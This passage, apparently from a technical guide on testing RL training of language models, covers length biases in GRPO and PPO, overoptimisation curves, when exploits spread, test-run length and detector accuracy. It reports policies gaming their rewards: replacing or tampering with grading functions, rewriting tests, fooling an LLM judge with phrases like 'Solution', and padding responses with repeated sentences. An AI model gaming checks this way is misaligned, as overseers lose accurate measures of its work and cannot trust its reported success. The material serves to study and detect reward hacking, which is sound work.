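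None of these tasks has answers that a program can check. For math, *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward with GRPO that added response length, as a fraction of the maximum, to the usual one point for a correct answer. With a limit of 3,072 tokens, a correct 300-token answer earns 1.1, and a wrong answer that fills the limit earns 1. By step 54, 52.9% of responses were hitting the limit before they finished, and accuracy had dropped sharply. A learned reward model that overrates long solutions creates the same incentive, but the developer can't see it in a formula.

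### Growth with real gains

Length can also rise in a healthy run, so longer responses alone are not a reason to stop training. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used PPO without a KL penalty to train Qwen2.5 base models, mainly on math. The reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. Training reward, response length and benchmark accuracy all rose together. The 32-billion-parameter model finished at 92.2% on MATH-500 and 48.1% on AIME 2024.

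Around step 680, reward and length both began to rise faster. Hu and colleagues read responses from before and after this point and found that the model reconsidered its work more noticeably in the later ones. Correct responses containing words such as "wait" or "recheck" were also longer than the average response. Longer reasoning may therefore have been helping, but such words are weak evidence that it was. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that self-reflection in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, another model trained with correctness rewards, did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

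Real gains don't require longer answers either. In Xin and colleagues' GRPO runs, responses got shorter over the first 30 steps under every reward they compared, including the ordinary correctness reward. Most of the accuracy gain came in the first 15 steps, as the policy dropped redundant text and learned to present its answers properly.

### Growth from the loss function

Some growth in response length is unrelated to what the reward favours. GRPO averages the per-token terms in each response. Suppose two wrong responses both have an advantage of −1, and one has 100 tokens while the other has 1,000. Each token gets a weight of −0.01 in the short response and −0.001 in the long one, so the update discourages the long response's tokens only a tenth as strongly. Among correct responses, the update encourages the tokens of shorter ones more strongly. Liu and colleagues argue that wrong answers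 therefore tend to get longer during training, even with a perfectly accurate reward.

Liu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with MATH problems. Under ordinary GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had begun to level off. They then removed the division by response length, along with GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. These changes limited the growth in length and made wrong answers on the benchmarks much shorter, without reducing reasoning performance.

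PPO's formula doesn't divide by response length, so in principle it lacks this bias. But Liu and colleagues found the division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero). Whether a PPO run has the bias therefore depends on its code, and the bias may have caused some of the growth in response length in Open-Reasoner-Zero. Dividing by a constant instead, such as the maximum number of tokens, removes it. Verma recommends correcting the length normalisation when responses gradually get longer but accuracy doesn't improve.

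Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, dispute this explanation because a longer response adds terms to the sum as well as to the divisor. For PPO, they attribute the growth to λ, the parameter in generalized advantage estimation. When λ is below 1, the final reward counts for less at tokens further from the end. Let R be the final reward minus the value network's last prediction, and T the number of tokens. Apart from errors in the value network, the average advantage over a long response is about

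R / (T · (1 − λ))

With λ = 0.95 and R = −0.5, the average per token is −0.1 for a 100-token response and −0.01 for a 1,000-token one. A longer response therefore gets a milder average penalty if it is wrong and a smaller average bonus if it is correct. The argument depends on dividing by length, since the total is about −10 in both cases. It is only suggestive, because it compares values of the loss, while PPO updates the policy through gradients.

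When λ = 1, the average advantage is about R at any length, so this effect disappears, but the unequal token weights that Liu and colleagues describe remain. Open-Reasoner-Zero used λ = 1, so any growth in response length caused by its loss function probably came from the token weights.

Fatemi and colleagues also ran PPO on four olympiad problems that their model never solved, so the reward stayed at −0.5. Responses still got longer, and the loss fell as they did. Because the reward never rose, the policy can't have been exploiting it or solving more problems. Four problems are too few to show how large the effect would be in an ordinary run.

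A fixed λ can cause another problem that resembles exploitation. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), training with λ = 0.99 fitted the training set fastest, but validation performance then declined markedly. With λ = 1 there was no such decline, though training was slower. At λ = 0.99, the final reward has a relative weight of 0.37 at a token 100 places before the end, and 0.00004 at one 1,000 places before it. The early part of a long response therefore learns mostly from the value network's predictions, including its errors. The paper instead sets

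λ = 1 − 1 / (α · L)

where L is the response length and α is a constant. This keeps the final reward's weight at the first token near exp(−1/α) for any length, or about 8% at the paper's preferred α of 0.4. A tester who sees long responses and declining validation results should check this setting before blaming the reward model.

### Very short responses

A collapse in length is more alarming than gradual growth, but it too has several possible causes. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence surged. The policy had learned to answer with phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, rewarded them even though it had the reference answer. The paper's term for the training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which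 covers both PPO and GRPO.

Zhao and colleagues left the problem out of this judge's prompt, so that it saw only the response and the reference answer. On MATH, this cut its average acceptance of ten such trick responses from 78.7% to 2.8%. In this run, the length was a strong clue because 30 tokens leave little room for the working of a hard problem, but it isn't proof, since a 30-token response can contain the right answer.

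In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to predict which of two research ideas would score higher on a benchmark. A correct prediction earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 3, with up to one more point for format. Near step 24,000, response length exploded and the reward dropped. Length then fell to 9 tokens and stayed there, while the reward recovered to about its earlier level. The policy had stopped reasoning and wrote only its prediction in the required format, but it seems to have kept giving right answers.

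Mule and colleagues call this reward hacking, which is fair if the aim was to produce explanations, but it isn't clear that correctness suffered. The reward compared each prediction with the real outcome, and a model trained this way scored 72.7% on the test set, up from 25.3% before training. Mule and colleagues don't say which checkpoint produced that score, so it may come from before the collapse. But another version, trained on examples to predict without reasoning, scored 77.1%, so the task evidently doesn't require written reasoning.

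The number of responses per step can also differ greatly between runs. Mule and colleagues used a batch size of 1 and groups of four responses. If each step covered one group, their 24,000 steps produced about 96,000 responses, roughly as many as Open-Reasoner-Zero sampled in 12 steps.

Response length can collapse even when the reward provides no training signal. Fatemi and colleagues trained with GRPO on four problems that the model couldn't solve. Every response in a group had the same reward, so every advantage was zero and only the KL penalty influenced the policy. Responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. They think this happened because short responses incur a smaller penalty.

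A moderate decline in response length may just mean that the policy is writing less redundant text. In one paper, after PPO on only eight MATH problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response on MATH-500 fell from 4,842 to 1,965 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 84.2% to 81.0%. The paper describes accuracy as stable, and average accuracy over four benchmarks rose slightly, but only because of a large gain on science questions. Accuracy fell a little on all three math benchmarks.

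### Beyond the average length

The average response length can stay the same while the responses themselves change. In Huang and colleagues' runs, the hacked policy produced both single characters and long stretches of gibberish. If half the responses have 1 token and half have 1,199, the average is 600, the same as if every response were an ordinary 600-token solution. A histogram at each checkpoint, or at least the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, would show the change.

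The truncation rate, the share of responses that hit the token limit before finishing, is worth plotting separately. A truncated response often has no final answer, so a rising rate can lower the policy's accuracy even if the reward model hasn't become less accurate. Raising the limit for one evaluation shows how many of those responses would have reached a correct answer.

Filtering prompts distorts response length as well as average reward. In *NGRPO* (2025), DAPO discarded problems on which every sampled response was correct. The remaining problems were harder, so responses were longer in training, but evaluation responses steadily got shorter. Testers should therefore measure length on the same unfiltered samples they use to measure reward.

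Extra length may be new reasoning or filler. Counting steps helps detect the padding that process rewards can encourage, but a tester also needs to measure repetition. One measure is the longest repeated substring, which is the longest sequence of tokens that occurs at least twice in a response. Suppose a 600-token response contains a 40-token sentence ten times in a row. The first nine copies match the last nine, so the longest repeated substring is 360 tokens, or 60% of the response. If other text separates the copies, the longest repeated substring may be only 40 tokens, so the tester should also record the share of ten-token sequences that have already appeared in the response.

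Some repetition is normal because solutions restate equations and programs contain similar lines. The baseline is therefore the amount of repetition in the starting policy's responses to the same prompts. Neither measure detects filler that the policy rewords each time.

To restore the reasoning missing from their policy's responses, Mule and colleagues penalised responses shorter than 600 characters and raised the KL coefficient. The policy then repeated three or four sentences before giving its prediction, which made its responses long enough to avoid the penalty, but they still contained no useful reasoning.

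Plotting the lengths of correct and incorrect responses separately also helps. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tracks the difference between them during training and finds that incorrect responses tended to be longer under GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. If incorrect responses get longer and correct ones don't, the loss function is a likely cause, because a reward model that scores longer responses higher should lengthen both.

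A difference in length between correct and incorrect responses at a single checkpoint is weak evidence of exploitation. One model that Fatemi and colleagues examined, before their own training, averaged 3,518 tokens for correct answers on MATH-500 and 11,519 for incorrect ones. The difference can also widen without exploitation, because an improving policy fails mainly on the hardest problems, which take longer to work through. Comparing lengths only on problems with both correct and incorrect responses reduces this effect.

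### Reward within length bands

If reward and length rise together, a tester can estimate how much of the gain comes from the shift towards longer responses. The method is to sort the responses into length bands and compare the average reward in each band at two checkpoints. Here is an invented example:

| | Short | Medium | Long | All responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responses, early | 50% | 30% | 20% | 100% |
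| Share of responses, late | 10% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| Average reward, early | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Average reward, late | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

The early average is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.34, and the late one is 0.1 × 0.22 + 0.3 × 0.42 + 0.6 × 0.62 = 0.52. To remove the change in length, the tester combines the late rewards with the early shares:

0.5 × 0.22 + 0.3 × 0.42 + 0.2 × 0.62 = 0.36

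With the original mix of lengths, the reward would have risen by only 0.02. The other 0.16 of the 0.18 gain comes from the move towards long responses. When rewards rise by different amounts in different length bands, the result depends on whether the tester weights the bands by their early or late shares of responses, so both results are worth reporting.

Singhal and colleagues did a similar calculation with bands 20 tokens wide, weighting each band by the number of responses from both models. Higher rewards within bands accounted for 2% of the gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is the least reliable, because PPO had lengthened the responses so much that few bands contained responses from both models. With a stronger KL penalty, the WebGPT figure was 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

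A result like this is a warning sign of exploitation but doesn't prove it. Harder problems may need longer answers, and Xin and colleagues found that their policies wrote more on the harder problems in MATH-500. If a policy used to fail a problem in 200 tokens and now solves it in 800, the calculation attributes the gain to length, even though the extra tokens contain the working that solved the problem. A healthy run with a correctness reward could produce the same figures as those in the table.

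The tester can distinguish these possibilities by applying the independent measure to the same bands. Suppose accuracy within each band doesn't change between the two checkpoints:

| Accuracy in short, medium and long responses | Overall accuracy, early | Overall accuracy, late |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 40%, 60% | 34% | 50% |
| 40%, 40%, 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 50%, 40%, 30% | 43% | 35% |

In the first row, the longer responses are better and the policy has improved. In the second, the reward model scores longer responses higher even though they are no more accurate. In the third, accuracy has fallen while the reward has risen, which is much stronger evidence of exploitation than the band calculation.

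To control for problem difficulty, the tester can compare pairs of correct responses to the same problem and check how often the longer one gets the higher reward. If this happens far more than half the time, the reward model probably favours length or something that accompanies it, such as more detailed explanation. Repeating the check with pairs of wrong responses shows whether the policy can also raise its reward by making a wrong answer longer.

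## How late exploitation can begin, and how long a test run should be

All the measurements described so far can miss exploitation if the run ends too early. PPO can't reinforce an exploit until the policy samples it, and a single sample changes the policy only slightly. The policy has to produce the exploit and earn reward for it many times before the exploit becomes common.

### The wait before an exploit spreads

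Suppose the policy produces a certain exploit once in 100,000 responses and samples 256 responses per step, the default setting of Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*. The chance that the exploit hasn't appeared after N steps is

(1 − 0.00001)^(256 · N)

| Steps | Responses sampled | Chance that the exploit has not appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25,600 | 77% |
| 400 | 102,400 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 256,000 | 8% |

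The exploit first appears after 391 steps on average. If each rewarded sample then doubles its probability, an invented assumption that probably overstates how fast it grows, the second appearance takes another 195 steps on average, the third another 98, and so on. After about 780 steps, the exploit appears roughly once per step, in 0.4% of responses. A check of 1,000 responses would contain about four exploits, too few to noticeably widen the gap between reward and accuracy. Seven more doublings, perhaps in fewer than ten steps, would take the exploit to half of all responses.

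Prime Intellect measured how long a rewarded behavior takes to spread by secretly rewarding a 1-billion-parameter model for using a particular word in stories about an ancient forest. The model wrote 128 responses per step. A word that initially appeared in 7.81% of responses appeared in half of them after 11 steps, and one that started at 1.56% took 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps, while "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and was still just short of half at step 100. The starting rates for "copper" and "Tuesday" are imprecise, since they match two occurrences and one occurrence in 640 responses, and a single occurrence is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.004% to 0.9%.

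Sampling the starting policy can't rule out a rare exploit either. In EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators*, about 10,000 attempts at the first checkpoint produced two exploits. Four types of exploit didn't appear until checkpoint 25, yet they ended up in 44% of attempts at the problems that allowed them. EleutherAI had fine-tuned the model on examples of other exploits, so these results don't show how quickly exploits would emerge under PPO. Even if all 10,000 attempts had been free of exploits, the true rate could have been 3 in 10,000, and a policy with that rate would sample an exploit every 13 steps on average.

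The starting rate only partly explains when exploitation begins. Deng and colleagues ran GRPO 325 times on LeetCode problems with planted loopholes, and defined onset as the first step at which at least half the responses were hacks. Some policies that hacked more at the start took longer to reach onset. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem all changed the onset step. Onset came at an earlier step with more responses per problem, but a step with 64 responses per problem samples four times as many responses as one with 16, so reaching onset may not have taken fewer responses in total.

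Onset also varied by chance. For each of eight training set-ups, Deng and colleagues compared the median onset of five runs with that of five others that differed only in their seed. The two medians differed by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% when the problems most prone to hacking came last. They were the same in the set-up with the lowest learning rate, probably because most runs never reached onset and Deng and colleagues recorded the final step instead.

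The starting model can matter even more than these settings. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a number puzzle in one file and its test in another, and let them rewrite both. Six of eight models trained directly with GRPO never learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned these six on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, of which 1.2% were hacks. The models still almost never cheated at first, but several began to exploit the test within 100 steps of GRPO, and two eventually cheated in more than 96% of their responses. Llama3.1-8B did not learn to cheat. A test run should therefore start from the exact checkpoint that the production run will use.

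Exploits also spread faster when the real task offers little further reward. Prime Intellect trained a model on writing tasks scored by checks, plus the hidden reward for using a word. When the reward was an average over seven checks, which the model could gradually improve, the word took 77 steps to reach half the responses. When the model had to pass every check to earn anything, which it almost never did, the word took 38 steps. With only the easiest check, which the model always passed, it took 47 steps. A tester who ends a run as soon as accuracy levels off may therefore stop when exploitation becomes the easiest way to gain reward.

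### The overoptimisation curve

The best-known account of late decline is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgements are expensive to collect, so Gao et al. used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in their place. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on preference labels from this model. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against the smaller models, in most runs without a KL penalty.

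The gold reward rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold reward, set to zero at the start, followed

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the runs and log is the natural logarithm. The peak is where the derivative is zero:

α − β · log d − β = 0

log d = α/β − 1

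d* = exp(α/β − 1)

With α = 1 and β = 0.3, d* is exp(2.33), or about 10.3, which is a KL divergence of about 106.

| d | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.59 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.09 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.03 |
| 28 | 786 | 0.00 |

A run that stopped at d = 5 would show only improvement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew in proportion to the steps. If the run took 500 steps to reach d = 5 and then continued, its gold reward would peak around step 1,030 and lose its entire gain by about step 2,800. The short run could still contain a warning, because the training reward model's score kept rising roughly in proportion to d and diverged from the gold reward before the peak.

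The peak's position is very sensitive to β. Lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from d = 10.3 to 20.1, nearly four times the KL divergence, so a peak forecast from the first part of a run could easily be far off. In the experiments, β fell as the reward model got larger, so the peak will probably come later if a developer tests with a small reward model and then switches to a larger one. The size of the policy seemed to matter less. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, but these were the only two sizes tested.

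*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits results from methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true reward, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

Neither study measured correctness on code or math, so the formula gives us reason to expect a late decline there, but we can't use it to predict when the decline will begin. The formula's reward falls without limit, whereas accuracy can't fall below zero. The formula's curve is also smooth, while a policy that finds a rare exploit can change within a few dozen steps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that their results may not hold for models capable of actively manipulating the reward model.

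### Late decline in PPO runs on dialogue

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained four models on dialogue with PPO and an ordinary learned reward model. With Gemma2-2B, the win rate against the starting model began to fall after about 10,000 steps while the reward kept rising. With Gemma2-9B the decline began after about 1,500 steps, and with Llama3.1-8B after about 1,600. Both larger models later collapsed completely. Qwen3-4B-Base showed no evident decline.

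A "step" here is one training example, so 10,000 steps amount to only 39 batches of 256 responses. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen on about a tenth of some 43,000 examples, or 4,300, which is less than half as many as Gemma2-2B had seen when it began to decline. Qwen's learning rate was also a third of Gemma2-2B's. Qwen may be more resistant, but its decline might also have begun later in a longer run.

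A second set of experiments shows that a longer run can reveal problems a shorter one misses. Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B on about 33,000 prompts from another dataset and compared ways of preventing reward hacking. After one pass, plain PPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 0.1% against the starting model. WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, reached 60.7%, and a method that rescales rewards between their running minimum and maximum reached 67.0%. Both looked like successful defences, but their win rates declined during a second pass.

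### Onset figures from different studies

The table adds results from earlier sections. Depending on the study, "onset" is the point where quality began to fall, where training collapsed or where half the responses used the exploit.

| Study | Algorithm | Task | Reward | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, Gemma2-9B | PPO | Dialogue | Learned reward model | 1,500 examples |
| Fu and colleagues, Llama3.1-8B | PPO | Dialogue | Learned reward model | 1,600 examples |
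| Fu and colleagues, Gemma2-2B | PPO | Dialogue | Learned reward model | 10,000 examples |
| Fu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | PPO | Dialogue | Learned reward model | None in about 4,300 examples |
| Fu and colleagues, Gemma2-9B | GRPO | Dialogue | Learned reward model | 3,400 examples, mild (17,000 responses) |
| Prime Intellect | RL with group-relative advantages | Short stories | Planted keyword reward | 11 to over 100 steps (1,400 to over 12,800 responses) |
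| Khalifa and colleagues, after fine-tuning on some hacks | GRPO | Number puzzle in code | Test that the policy can rewrite | Within 100 steps |
| Cheng and colleagues, summed step scores | RLOO | Math | Process reward model | Step 25 (12,800 responses) |
| Cheng and colleagues, lowest step score | RLOO | Math | Process reward model | Step 270 (138,000 responses) |
| Zhang and colleagues, number puzzles | PPO | Arithmetic | Outcome reward model | About 2,500 minibatch updates |
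| Huang and colleagues | GRPO | Math | Matcher plus fine-tuned judging model | About 450 iterations (3.7 million responses) |
| Shen and colleagues | PPO | Math, code, writing and others | Verifiers and reward models | Peak near step 3,500 |

The onsets range from about 1,400 responses to 3.7 million. Some of this spread comes from differences in learning rates and definitions, but no step count in the table is a safe length for all runs. Onset also depends on the type of flaw, even within one set-up. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reproduced six kinds of hacking and found that their onsets varied substantially.

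The two Gemma2-9B rows come closest to a fair comparison of PPO with GRPO, because both runs used the same policy learning rate. GRPO's decline came later and was milder than PPO's. The comparison covers only one model on one dialogue dataset, with a win rate measured on 256 test prompts, so it would be risky to use it to estimate how much GRPO results understate the danger in PPO.

### Settings that delay onset

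Developers usually take some precautions against reward hacking, and a clean result holds only for the precautions in force during the test.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the KL penalty worked like early stopping. For any given KL divergence, the gold reward was about the same with or without the penalty, but the penalised policy stopped moving away from its starting point sooner. If this is right, a heavily penalised run can show no exploitation because the policy hasn't moved far enough for the gold reward to fall. They caution that the result may depend on their other settings. Fu and colleagues found that raising the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score but improved the win rate.

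A higher learning rate moves the policy further per step, but it can also change which exploits spread. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a model with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems. The verifier accepted one wrong answer per problem, and they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, training suppressed it in all ten seeds at the three lowest learning rates and amplified it in all ten at the two highest. The suppression comes from shared parameters. If "47" earns reward on one problem and none on the other 63, training on those 63 lowers its probability on every problem. Accuracy also collapsed at the high learning rates, so a tester who raises the learning rate to provoke exploitation may just break the policy.

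In experiments by Fu and colleagues, a fixed ceiling on the reward delayed hacking. So did their own method, which subtracts a reference response's score from the response's score and applies the logistic function to the difference. The result can't exceed 1, so a policy gains almost nothing by raising an already high score. With this method, the win rate held up through the second pass. Clipping the reward to within one standard deviation of its running average failed, with a win rate of 0% after one pass. A likely reason is that the running average rises with the reward, which raises the limit too.

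**Refreshed reward models.** A developer can periodically train a new reward model on the policy's latest responses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton estimated the benefit by assuming that k reward models each cover a distance of d/k, with the same α and β each time. Adding up the k gains gives

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d + β · log k)

and the peak moves to k times its original distance. Four reward models would move it from d = 10.3 to about 41. This is a calculation, not an experiment, and they expect it to fail once the intervals get too short. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, did retrain a reward model, using examples of the exploits they had found, and the policy still hacked it.

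Baldo and colleagues' method, Dynalize, updates its penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 responses and describes any bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. A judging model then deducts 0.5 points for each listed habit in a response. They tested Dynalize on counselling and creative writing with a GRPO variant, for 200 steps of 512 responses. With the reward model alone, the counselling benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, although the reward model's score kept rising. With Dynalize, the benchmark score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. This decline was smaller, but the run was too short to show whether it would continue.

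**Gradient regularisation.** Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add a penalty on the squared length of the gradient. Their idea is that exploits tend to be sharp peaks of the reward, where small changes to the policy change the score a lot, and that the penalty steers training towards flatter ones. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on grade-school math problems with a GRPO variant and a small judging model as the reward:

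| Regularisation | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.5% |
| None | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 67.8% |

So the same reward produced either a ruined policy or a much better one, depending on the regulariser. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method wouldn't avoid an exploit on a flat peak and might even favour it.

They also report a late decline with an answer checker on MATH. Without regularisation, accuracy on the hardest fifth of problem categories rose from 11.7% to 15.2% by step 250, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000, while the easiest categories kept improving slightly. They call this reward hacking, but they don't show that the checker accepted wrong answers, so forgetting or overfitting would explain the decline equally well. Whatever the cause, a 250-step run would have missed the decline.

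### Choosing the length of a test run

Published math and code runs vary widely in length. *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a 432-step run and describes its method as avoiding reward hacking. Its evidence is that the policy's outputs stayed varied, which doesn't establish that the reward stayed accurate. The run was also slightly shorter than the 450 iterations after which Huang and colleagues' reward diverged from correctness. Shen and colleagues' PPO run and the GRPO run that Fetanat scored both lasted about 4,000 steps, so a test of a few hundred steps covers only a small part of a run that long.

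The test run should be at least as long as the planned production run and use the same starting checkpoint, prompts, responses per step, regularisation and learning-rate schedule. Many schedules reduce the learning rate to near zero by the final step, so a 500-step run with its own schedule isn't equivalent to the first 500 steps of a 4,000-step run. If the developer later extends production beyond the tested length, a test that found no exploitation doesn't cover the extra steps.

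The report should give the KL divergence at every checkpoint as well as the step, because two runs of 4,000 steps can end up at very different distances from the initial policy. It should also say whether the figure is per token or per response. A divergence of 0.05 per token is 30 for a 600-token response, and the overoptimisation formula uses the figure for the whole response. Comparing KL divergences makes sense only within one algorithm, because Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that PPO reached a far higher divergence than picking the best of several samples did, for similar gains in reward.

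A policy that shows no exploitation at the final checkpoint may also be about to start. In coding runs, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) probed policies for an understanding of the reward's flaws, and the probe's score rose about 40 steps before the rate of hacking did. If no such probe is available, running a few hundred steps past the planned end gives some margin.

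The tester should then add a stress run with the same reward but weaker regularisation, and continue it until the policy has moved further than it will in production. Suppose the production run has a KL coefficient of 0.02 and ends at a KL divergence of 36, so d, the square root of the divergence, is 6. The stress run could set the coefficient to zero and continue to a divergence of 144, where d is 12. If d grows in proportion to steps and reaches 3 after 500 steps, the stress run will take about 2,000 steps. It's best to weaken only the KL penalty at first, since a higher learning rate can change which exploits spread.

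If the stress run starts to exploit the reward model at a divergence of 100, the production run has a reasonable margin, provided the two runs had similar gaps between reward and accuracy at the distances they share. If the stress run starts at 25 and the production run is still clean at 36, distance alone doesn't explain the difference. The penalty may be blocking the exploit, or the production run may not have sampled it yet. Repeating the production run with another seed would help tell which. If the stress run also stays clean, the tester still needs to confirm that the measurements would have caught an exploit.

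## Reading the responses, and checking the test with a planted loophole

Someone has to read the responses, because averages can look healthy while a policy exploits its reward. A few exploits among 1,000 responses barely widen the gap between reward and accuracy. Others don't lower accuracy because the policy adds them to correct answers. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, trained a model on coding problems where a response could replace the function that graded it. In tests after training, 14% of its responses both replaced the function and solved the problem, and all of these count as ordinary successes in an accuracy score.

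### Which responses to read

Most randomly chosen responses will be ordinary answers, so targeted samples find exploits faster. At each checkpoint, the tester can pull out about 50 responses of each of these kinds:

- the highest-scoring responses, after subtracting the starting policy's average reward on the same prompt, because a reward model's scores aren't comparable across prompts
- responses on which the reward and the independent measure disagree, mainly wrong answers with high rewards
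- responses to prompts where the reward has jumped since the last checkpoint but correctness hasn't improved, which requires a fixed set of prompts such as the held-out problems

At two minutes each, 150 responses take five hours to read. Reading them can reveal an exploit but not how common it is, because the tester picked them for being suspicious. Estimating that requires a random sample. If 1% of responses use an exploit, 300 random responses have a 95% chance of including at least one that does (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.951). If only 0.1% do, the same chance requires about 3,000 responses.

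Reviewers should not know a response's reward or which checkpoint produced it. Mixing in responses from the starting policy shows how often reviewers call an ordinary answer a hack.

Searching the policy's written reasoning for words such as "exploit" or "bypass" is quicker but unreliable early in training. EleutherAI tried this on exploits from a model it had fine-tuned to hack coding problems. At an early checkpoint, 35 of 56 exploits (about 63%) had no such word in their reasoning. At a later checkpoint, the share had fallen to 17% of 192 exploits. The early exploits looked accidental, as if ordinary reasoning had happened to end in exploitative code.

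### Suspicious behavior without extra reward

Reading only high-reward samples can miss suspicious behavior, because that behavior often fails to earn reward. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reviewed how a coding model, Qwen-Turbo, tried to repair software during reinforcement learning, where the reward depended on passing tests. The team had already closed some known loopholes, for example by removing later fixes from each repository's history.

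| Behavior | Share of attempts | Share of these that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Changing the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the grading software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the official solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

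Only attempts showing the last two behaviors passed more often than average. Attempts that tampered with the grading software passed least often, so a reviewer who read only passing attempts would have missed more than half of the tampering cases.

Tampering may still help the policy despite its low pass rates, because the policy may tamper mainly on hard problems. Suppose honest attempts solve 20% of the hard problems, tampering passes 40% of them, and the policy never tampers on easy ones. Tampering's pass rate is then well below the overall average of 60%, but it doubles the chance of reward on hard problems, so training will reinforce it. Comparing attempts at the same problem with and without tampering would separate the effect of tampering from that of difficulty.

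The Qwen Team's reviewers prioritized attempts that had passed the tests or triggered an automatic monitor. This is a sensible way to find exploits that already earn reward, but reviewers would rarely see an unfamiliar exploit that usually fails, which is another reason to include a random sample of attempts.

### What automatic detectors catch

Reading thousands of responses by hand isn't practical, so testers also use automatic detectors. The simplest is a judging model told to look for hacking instead of checking the answer. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) gave six general-purpose models 5,021 responses from six public datasets and asked for the probability that each was reward hacking. The best model had an AUROC of 0.962, where 0.5 is chance. Performance varied widely between models. At a threshold of 0.5, the false-alarm rate was 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and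 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano.

The four strongest judges with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on two datasets of long, multi-turn records of tool use. Those datasets also differ in their exploits and labels, so length and tool use may not fully explain the drop. Removing the policy's reasoning from the input raised the AUROC of a small judge, Qwen3.5-4B, from 0.779 to 0.849, but lowered that of Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.977 to 0.950. A tester should therefore validate a judge on the input format it will receive during the run.

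TRACE, one of the two harder datasets, contains 517 synthetic coding conversations, 268 of them with hacks. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) built it for *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, where they compared judging each conversation alone with judging it in a group of up to ten. GPT-5.2, the best model, scored 45% when it judged conversations alone and 63% when it judged them in groups. A tester could similarly show a judge several responses to one prompt, so that an odd one stands out.

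The paper describes the 63% as the share of hacks that GPT-5.2 detected, but it is a macro F1, the average of one F1 score for hacked conversations and one for clean ones. For hacked conversations, F1 combines the share of hacks caught with the share of flags that are right. On the full dataset, a judge that never raised a false alarm would score 63% if it caught only 35% of hacks, and 45% if it caught one in eight. Claude Opus 4.5 came close to this pattern when it judged conversations alone, raising no false alarms but catching very few hacks.

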